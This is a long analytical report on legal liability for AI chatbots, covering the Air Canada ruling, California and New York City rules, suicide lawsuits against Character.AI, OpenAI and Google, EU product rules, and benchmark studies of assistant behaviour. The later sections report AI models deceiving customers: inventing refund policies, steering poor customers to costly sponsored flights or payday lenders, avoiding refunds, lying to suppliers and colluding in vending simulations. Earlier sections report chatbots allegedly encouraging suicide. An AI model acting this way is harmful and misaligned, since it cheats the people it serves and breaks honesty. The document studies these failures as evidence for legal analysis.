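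The number of rulings is a poor guide to how often assistants mislead people. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months before bringing a claim over a few hundred dollars. Other customers presumably give up, or accept a voucher like the $200 coupon Air Canada said it had provided. In June 2026, DLA Piper found no similar decision by an American court. The closest American cases alleged that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

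An award of C$812 gives a large airline little reason to spend more on testing. If it expected ten such claims a year, avoiding them all would save about C$8,000, not counting staff time and bad publicity. Both firms reacted to the complaint long before any ruling. Air Canada had noted the fault a year before it lost, and Aesthetify changed its chatbot before the association sued. This suggests that an easy way to complain may do more to correct individual errors than the threat of a small judgment, though neither case shows a firm checking its assistant for similar errors.

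### California and the autonomy defence

A California statute bars one of the arguments that failed in Canada and Germany. The legislature passed AB 316 in 2025, adding section 1714.46 to the state's civil code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) mentions children whom AI had coaxed into self-harm, but the statute refers only to "a harm", which could also include a lost refund.

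The law was largely a precaution. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, found no defendant who had successfully used the defence that an AI acted autonomously. It gave Air Canada as an example of a defendant who had tried, and quoted a news report that attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline. The phrase actually came from Rivers's summary of the airline's position.

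Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, did not defend the argument itself but feared that judges would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that something else had caused the harm or that another party shared the blame. A later analysis, *AB 316*, records that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence were still allowed. The final text expressly lets a defendant present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

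A deployer can therefore still make much of its old argument by claiming that the false answers were unforeseeable. Aesthetify claimed that its chatbot had acted autonomously, and also that the clinic had no reason to expect the false answers. In California it could no longer use the chatbot's autonomy as a defence, but it could tell a jury that nobody could have predicted what the model would write. The result would depend on whether the judge asked if a clinic could foresee the exact words of a false answer, or only that a language model would sometimes invent a qualification. A clinic can easily foresee the second but not the first, so AB 316 would achieve little if courts asked only about the exact words.

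The hotel and the developer in the example of the step-free room would both come under the statute, so neither could blame the assistant, though each could still blame the other. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity from liability discourages care and that the bill would ensure firms developed and deployed AI carefully. The argument is sensible, but nobody has won with the defence that the law removes, so the law mainly preserves the incentives firms already had. Any increase in spending on alignment work is likely to be small.

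### A right to reach a person

California's other law, AB 1609, concerns what happens when an assistant cannot help. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present a customer-service chatbot as human and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

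During business hours, the company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. It must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes each and an hour in total. Commercially reasonable procedures designed to meet these targets count as good faith, so one long wait would not necessarily break the law.

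Only public prosecutors can enforce the statute, so a customer who never reached an agent cannot sue under it. The customer can still bring any claims they have under other laws. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The statute does not require the chatbot's answers to be correct, and a right to reach a person helps only customers who suspect something is wrong. Moffatt called an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against late applications, and Moffatt had no reason to ask about it because the chatbot had already given a clear answer.

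The law does not cover some of the customers who most need help from a person. It exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments, billing and insurance, and it exempts credit bureaus. A patient confused by a hospital bill, or someone in debt who is disputing an entry on a credit report, may be more vulnerable than a traveller asking about a fare. The revenue threshold also excludes smaller firms, including many landlords and family hotels.

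Software suppliers have begun to offer the transfers to human staff that the law requires. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building them into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Suppliers might have done this anyway, since customers dislike being trapped with a chatbot. But the new pricing changes deployers' incentives, because they save a fee when the assistant hands over a case. A firm that spends money on these transfers can protect customers from a bad assistant without improving the assistant.

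### New York City's proposed rule

New York City's proposal of 20 October 2026 deals more directly with wrong answers. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would require companies to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, the rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city and to systems where technology handles substantially all communication.

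*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the draft rule as saying that a company that promised customer service would violate it if the company repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that did not address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or erroneous information. If wrong answers must also be repeated and unreasonable to count, a single mistake like the one that cost Moffatt C$650 would probably not be a violation.

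The city would presume that a company was breaking the rule if its automated system gave customers no way to reach a person. The company could try to prove otherwise, as coach owners could in the early passenger cases. A company could satisfy the city by letting customers take one simple step, such as pressing zero, to join a queue with an estimated wait. If staff were unavailable or the queue was too long, the company could offer an alternative such as an email address or a callback.

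Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. Those sums are small for a large company unless the city counts each affected customer separately. Brinsa adds that violators would have to compensate the people they harmed, which could cost much more when an assistant has given thousands of customers the same wrong answer about refunds. Under a general clause in the draft, relying on a technology is no defence to a violation of any law the department enforces. This clause resembles AB 316, but it would apply in cases brought by the city, not in a customer's own lawsuit.

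The draft's record-keeping duty is the part closest to alignment work. At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated conversations resolved the customer's problem without a transfer, and how many involved someone who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Brinsa explains that firms often judge a chatbot by how many conversations never reach an employee, a measure that counts a customer who gives up the same as one who got an answer. A deployer that rewards its supplier for such results may be paying for an assistant that wears people down. Counting repeat visits would reveal some of these failures but miss the customers who never came back.

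The city's draft cites a 2023 survey by the research company Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The survey predates the current generation of assistants, so the percentages may well have changed. Billing disputes are still harder for an assistant that cannot access the account or approve a refund, and a better language model alone would not solve that.

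The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Two days before it, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) still listed the chatbot rule as a proposal and advised companies to comment before the city settled the text. The department must now complete a lengthy rulemaking before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. A separate bill, introduced on 12 November, would let it act more quickly against firms that take unfair advantage of a consumer's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity". That wording is closer than anything in AB 316 or AB 1609 to the old concern for travellers who had to trust an innkeeper, but under the bill the city would still decide whether to bring a case.

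## Claims that chatbots harmed vulnerable users

The most serious lawsuits over chatbots concern suicides, killings and psychiatric crises. Most defendants are developers that offer a chatbot directly to the public, such as OpenAI and Character.AI, rather than firms like Air Canada that use one to serve their customers.

A developer of this kind cannot blame a deployer for setting the chatbot up badly. It trains the model, writes the safety rules, stores the conversations and can close an account. Its users may discuss private matters with the chatbot for months, whereas a hotel guest might send a hotel's chatbot a few messages about a room. Because the alleged harm is physical or psychiatric, claimants avoid most of the obstacles facing a customer who has lost only money. These cases could therefore clarify what developers owe their users without changing a hotel's duties much.

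As of the latest reports, none of the cases had reached a verdict. Nearly everything known about the conversations comes from the claimants' complaints and the companies' replies.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk with AI characters, and he mostly chose ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted, that some characters had sexual conversations with him, and that many insisted they were real people. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a character encouraged him to "come home" to her.

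Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. The order therefore contains legal rulings but no findings about what caused Sewell's death.

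Strict liability for a design defect applies only to products, and courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Conway let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design defects were the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to report problems or block indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects.

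That reasoning supports many claims, because a lawyer can trace almost any bad answer to a design choice. The guest whom the hotel's assistant misinformed about step-free access could not call the false sentence a defective product, but she might argue that the hotel designed the assistant badly by letting it answer questions about access without checking the room records.

Garcia's negligence claim also survived, because she had alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. For her failure-to-warn claim, it was enough to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. Her deceptive-practices claim, based on characters that said they were human, survived too. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company had directed its conduct at Sewell, not his mother.

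The claim against Google matters most to firms that build on another company's model. In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google built the underlying model and then supplied computing services tailored to the startup's needs. Conway found these allegations sufficient, but said it would not have been enough for Character Technologies merely to use similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that helped a hotel build its assistant could face a similar claim, while one that only sold access to a general model would have a better defence. This could discourage developers from helping deployers with safety, because a claimant could use that help as evidence of integration.

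Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. The prospect of a large judgment deters a company less when it is close to insolvency, whatever standard of care the court applies.

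### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son advice about suicide and offered to help him write a note (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). The second allegation resembles a claim against an innkeeper who sees a guest in danger and does nothing.

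However, the parents have mostly relied on other legal claims. MLex's *Matthew and Maria Raine* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, as well as claims for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law. Ayanian doubts that courts will extend strict liability to language models, because courts have usually treated software as a service.

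OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). To prove causation in California, a claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. A user's earlier illness therefore weakens the case on causation but does not necessarily defeat it. If the user told the chatbot about the illness, that also strengthens the argument that the company could have foreseen the harm.

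On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits, over the objections of Raine's father and of First County Bank, another claimant. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes the order and the petition that led to it. In the petition, the claimants' lawyers blame design features such as a memory that stores intimate details, displays of human-like empathy, and a tendency to agree with and flatter users (sycophancy). Alignment work often aims to reduce sycophancy, so liability on this theory would give developers a direct reason to fund that work.

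Five of the eight cases discussed in the petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Four claimants rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. They cite a statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. The word "deliberately" will probably be an obstacle, since the claimants would have to attribute intent to the company or its software.

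The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, and Microsoft is now also a defendant (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits on 16 October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, whose family alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The other two claimants say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering. All three suits claim both product liability and negligence.

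Other claimants are suing over violence and medical advice. One federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged him. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case while a related state case continued (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), but he did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. They say ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

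On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and more than 20 suits were then pending against the company, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

### The argument for a duty to protect

A claimant who alleges that a chatbot encouraged a suicide does not need to show a special relationship, because ordinary negligence law covers claims that a developer's own product created or increased a danger. A special relationship matters when the danger came from elsewhere and the chatbot only received signs of it, because there is usually no duty to rescue without one.

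To get around that rule, the claimant must first show a relationship that resembles one the courts already recognise. She can argue that the company invited the user to confide in its chatbot and that the user came to depend on it, much as a traveller depends on an innkeeper. She must then show that the company knew, or should have known, of a serious danger, for example because its software had flagged the account. She must also identify a reasonable step the company failed to take, such as ending the conversation, suspending the account or calling an emergency contact, and prove that this step would probably have prevented the harm.

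When the victim is someone other than the user, the usual model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar told his doctors at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after finding him rational, and he later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect a third party. Once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, they must use reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim.

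By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 allow them to, and four recognise no such duty. She thinks a duty to warn could be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists in one respect, because a general-purpose chatbot has weaker obligations of confidentiality. But even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and an AI company's reviewers may have no clinical training. A therapist also has far fewer patients than a popular chatbot has users. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so a system that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week would produce 7,000 false alarms a week. If staff reported all the flagged users to the police, the duty would harm many people who had only vented or written fiction.

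Lior's main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Staff discussed whether to tell the authorities and decided that the content did not meet the company's threshold, an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The following February she killed eight people and herself. Because software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it, the company's knowledge would be easier to prove than in most cases, but it is much less clear whether the company could have identified the victims.

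In *Gavalas v. Google*, Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged Jonathan to die so that he and the chatbot could be together. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks and that no one restricted it. He is suing for design defects, failure to warn and negligence. Lior argues that the flags could also support a duty to protect, which Google might have met by limiting Jonathan's access.

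Conway rejected a special-relationship argument in *Garcia*. Florida law can require a defendant that has taken custody and control of a person, as a hospital does, to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of her son and relied instead on its control over an app that allegedly targeted children. Conway found that she had cited no authority for extending the duty this way. The Massachusetts judges who ruled for Motel 6 similarly distinguished a motel from institutions with more custody over people.

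Earlier claims against websites faced a similar difficulty. In *Beckman v. Match.com*, a woman argued that a dating site should have warned her about a man she met there, who later attacked her. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the claim in 2017 because it found no special relationship between the site and its subscriber. Two years later, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, a federal appeals court ruled for a social website on which a man had found the dealer who sold him the drugs that killed him. It held that the site's operator owed him no duty because its neutral tools for connecting users had not created the risk.

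Claimants have done better by challenging how products are designed. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed product claims over certain features of social media platforms. A year later a magistrate judge in Florida recommended treating the dating app Grindr as a product in a case about its failure to detect children's ages, but the parties ended the case before the trial judge adopted that view. This approach also has limits. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies over children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

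Chatbot developers are in a weaker position than Match.com in one respect, because a chatbot's words come from the developer's own model, while Match.com was accused of failing to warn about another person. In California, AB 316 also prevents the developer from arguing that the model acted on its own. This difference strengthens claims that a chatbot caused harm, but it does not help plaintiffs when a user only disclosed plans to the chatbot.

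OpenAI relies on that gap in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

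The outcome of these claims could depend on whether courts require actual knowledge of the danger. If they do, developers will have a reason not to monitor conversations. *Tarasoff* also covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, and a similar standard for AI companies would remove much of that incentive. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence now that the risk is well known. A "should have known" standard would probably lead companies to spend more on monitoring, but some of that monitoring would involve reading private conversations.

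### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts have applied it to damages claims as well as criminal laws. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred every claim in *Garcia*. The company cited cases in which courts had dismissed suits blaming films, games or other media for suicides and killings. It also claimed that users had a right to receive what its characters wrote. The think tank AEI thinks much precedent supports the first argument.

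Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model did so. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. She left open whether the output was speech for later in the case, which then ended in a settlement.

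The same dispute has arisen over the Florida State shooting, where the widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The First Amendment defense is strongest when a claimant complains about ideas. It is a greater obstacle to the Habib family's complaint about philosophical conversations than to a complaint about missing age checks, which does not depend on any particular message. The defense should be of little use to a hotel or an airline, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

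### California's SB 243 and the duty-of-care bills

Legislatures can create a duty even where courts have not recognised a special relationship. California did so with SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators may offer them only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

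Operators have further duties to users they know are children. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027 they must also report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

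Under the statute, claimants do not need the argument that failed in *Garcia*, but the statute protects against only some failures. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If so, a chatbot can keep making referrals while a dangerous conversation continues, and the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. The duty to prevent harmful content is stricter and would require a developer to test long conversations.

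SB 243 excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. A hotel therefore has no duty under SB 243 to ensure that its booking assistant responds to a guest who mentions suicide, even though that guest may be as vulnerable as a user of Character.AI. The exclusion makes sense for routine questions, but it means that distressed customers of banks, landlords and insurers must rely on the general law.

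Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted on 30 November that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The advocacy group argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to withdraw, and wants Congress to require developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and publish the results of safety evaluations. Its proposal would directly require some alignment work, whereas a court normally examines a company's testing only after someone has been harmed.

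The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product-liability claims against developers for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill might therefore give a hotel that used a model as supplied little reason to improve it, although state law could still make the hotel liable. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The Illinois bill would go further than any duty of care by making chatbot providers strictly liable.

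### The European Union's product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. American judges are still debating whether to do so. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

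The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes at all. It does not cover pure economic loss. The hotel guest could try to bring a claim under the Directive if she broke her wrist on the steps, but not if her only losses were the taxi fare and the cost of another room. The Directive would not cover Moffatt's lost bereavement discount either.

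Even a claim for the broken wrist would be hard to decide, because the Directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The hotel could argue that its assistant had merely given the guest wrong information, and she would answer that the software had malfunctioned by inventing an answer. The dispute resembles Conway's distinction between design and content, and European courts will have to decide whether a language model's false reply is information or a defect in the product.

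Several rules make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to disprove it, and good testing records would help.

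The Directive makes manufacturers and the makers of defective components liable, and it treats a business that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer. A hotel chain that presented an assistant as its own might therefore be liable together with the model's developer. Neither could use a disclaimer to avoid liability to an injured person.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after release if they still control the product, for instance through updates, so a developer that keeps changing its model would have reason to keep testing it. But unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The railway in *Readhead* avoided liability for its flawed wheel on similar grounds. Like the rule in that case, this defence weakens the incentive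 to pay for research into better tests.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped customers with purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to ease the burden of proof in claims that depend on fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European customer who loses only money must therefore rely on national law or on other consumer rules, such as the German law that the consumer association used against Aesthetify.

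## What tests show about assistants and the customers who rely on them

The lawsuits over suicides and violence rest on allegations about particular conversations. Researchers have also run many thousands of test conversations in which they controlled the assistant's instructions and knew the right answer. The case for a special duty assumes that assistants often fail or mislead customers and that customers cannot easily protect themselves, and the test results help check both assumptions.

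### Following the firm's rules

Tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), has an AI model act as a customer-service agent. Each task has a simulated customer with a goal, a database of accounts and orders, and rules the assistant must follow, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). For example, the assistant should refuse to refund a non-refundable ticket. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, and 114 telecom tasks in its successor, tau2-bench.

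One correct answer is little evidence that an assistant will answer the same question correctly for thousands of customers. Tau-bench therefore uses a measure called pass^k, which, according to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), tests whether an agent behaves consistently across repeated trials. If an assistant handles a task correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. Under the same assumption, a hotel assistant that answers a question about step-free access correctly 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of answering ten guests in a row correctly.

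Two assistants that both average 90% can differ greatly on this measure. If one always fails the same tenth of the tasks, it still scores 90% when it has to complete each task ten times in a row. If the other fails every task one time in ten, at random, its score falls to 35%. A hotel that tested each task once would find all of the first assistant's faults but miss most of the second's. Deployers therefore have to spend more on testing to learn how a less predictable model behaves.

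Benchmarks can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a program that did nothing would pass 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because the right response to those tasks was a refusal, which also leaves the database unchanged. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that tau2-bench also checks what the assistant tells the customer. Even so, a deployer should look separately at results on tasks where the customer was entitled to something.

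*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how assistants reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Its 120 tasks covered banking, telecoms, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits, and were linked to regulatory requirements. In one example, a customer tells a bank about a payment she did not authorise. If the bank wants written confirmation, a US rule requires it to tell her so and give her the address to send it to. Two assistants could file identical disputes even though only one gave her that notice.

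Seven models attempted the tasks over 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 13.8%, so four-fifths of the apparent successes broke at least one requirement. In the benchmark's default mode, software submits a request only after the customer has confirmed the details, but that step does not check whether the assistant has given the required notices.

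The grading was strict, since a single failed check, however minor, failed the whole run. Software engineers reviewed the regulatory requirements, and Yu and colleagues do not treat a failure as proof that a real firm would have broken the law. The gap is still large enough to matter for spending on alignment work. A deployer that judges its assistant by how many problems it resolves would count most of these runs as successes and see no reason to fix the failures.

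### When the firm gains at the customer's expense

An assistant can follow its instructions and still serve the customer badly. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an alternative at little more than half the price. There were 100 trials for each type of customer and level of reasoning. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%.

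The researchers then varied the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They treated the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation as the sum of a baseline tendency, a term for the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and a term for the commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Almost all had a moderate to high baseline, so a deployer that mentions a sponsor in its instructions might get biased advice even if the sponsor pays very little.

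An obvious precaution is to tell the assistant to put customers first. With that instruction, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped altogether. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time, even when told to act only in the customer's interest. A deployer therefore can't assume such an instruction works without testing it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

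Lying about what a customer is owed is different from recommending an expensive flight. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for such lying with KnownLieBench, a benchmark of 112 cases on topics including refunds, security deposits, health-insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of them the customer is entitled to what they ask for, and in the other 48 the assistant should refuse.

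Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the customer is owed. They score it for deception only if it answers correctly, so they do not mistake ignorance for lying. The model then deals with a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. One set contains no conflicting incentive, another gives the model a business reason to deny the claim but does not mention lying, and the third tells it to deny the claim and invent an explanation. In one illustration, an assistant that knows a customer is owed a refund makes up a policy about opened packages.

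The tests covered eighteen models in more than 18,000 conversations. With only a business incentive, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight fields. Most models lied substantially more when explicitly instructed to deceive. In five fields, the most common way of deceiving customers was to invent a policy, which a customer would find hard to spot without reading the real one.

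The benchmark also provides some of the most direct evidence that alignment work can help. Further training that rewarded honesty significantly reduced lying, while training that rewarded business goals did not significantly increase it. This suggests developers can reduce such dishonesty if they have a reason to pay for the training. A hotel that uses another company's model can benefit by choosing a more honest one.

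In Vending-Bench 2, a longer simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a for-profit vending-machine business over a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds. According to Claude World, the model's end-of-year review described this as a success that had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year".

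Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned. In one case it lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, and that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A deployer therefore needs to repeat its tests each time it moves to a new model.

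These simulations pushed the models unusually hard towards profit, with no human supervision. A hotel's booking assistant has a narrower job and normally cannot decide whether to pay refunds. But a firm that lets its assistant make that decision and gives it a target for reducing refunds comes much closer to the conditions in the simulations.

The developer's interests can also affect an assistant's answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Some companies' models played down controversies about their own maker more than those about other companies. The stories had little to do with customer service, but a deployer that uses such a model could introduce this bias without intending to.

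### Customers who are poor, in debt or ill

Wu and colleagues gave simulated customers details that suggested either a high or a low income. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of the richer customers and 48.6% of the poorer ones. Most models protected the poorer customers somewhat more.

There were exceptions. In a second experiment, customers asked to book a particular flight, and researchers recorded whether the assistant mentioned a sponsored alternative. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one to 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones, and Qwen 3 Next showed a similar gap. In another test, the models recommended the more expensive flight an average of 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one, and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

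In the most worrying test, the researchers told ten models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A customer with serious money problems then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of trials, but each of the other nine did so in at least 60%. The instruction allowed the models not to mention the loans, and Claude's results show that a model could do this. Most of the models treated vulnerable customers badly, but the experiment had no comparison group of customers without money problems, so it doesn't show whether they treated other customers any better.

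The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives the example of a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. A model advised weighing once or twice a week, measuring the waist and eating fewer calories than the body uses. The advice was factually sound for most people, but it encouraged habits that could trigger a relapse in this user. An assistant can avoid this only if it has information about the illness or asks about it, and a deployer that tests it with average customers will miss the problem.

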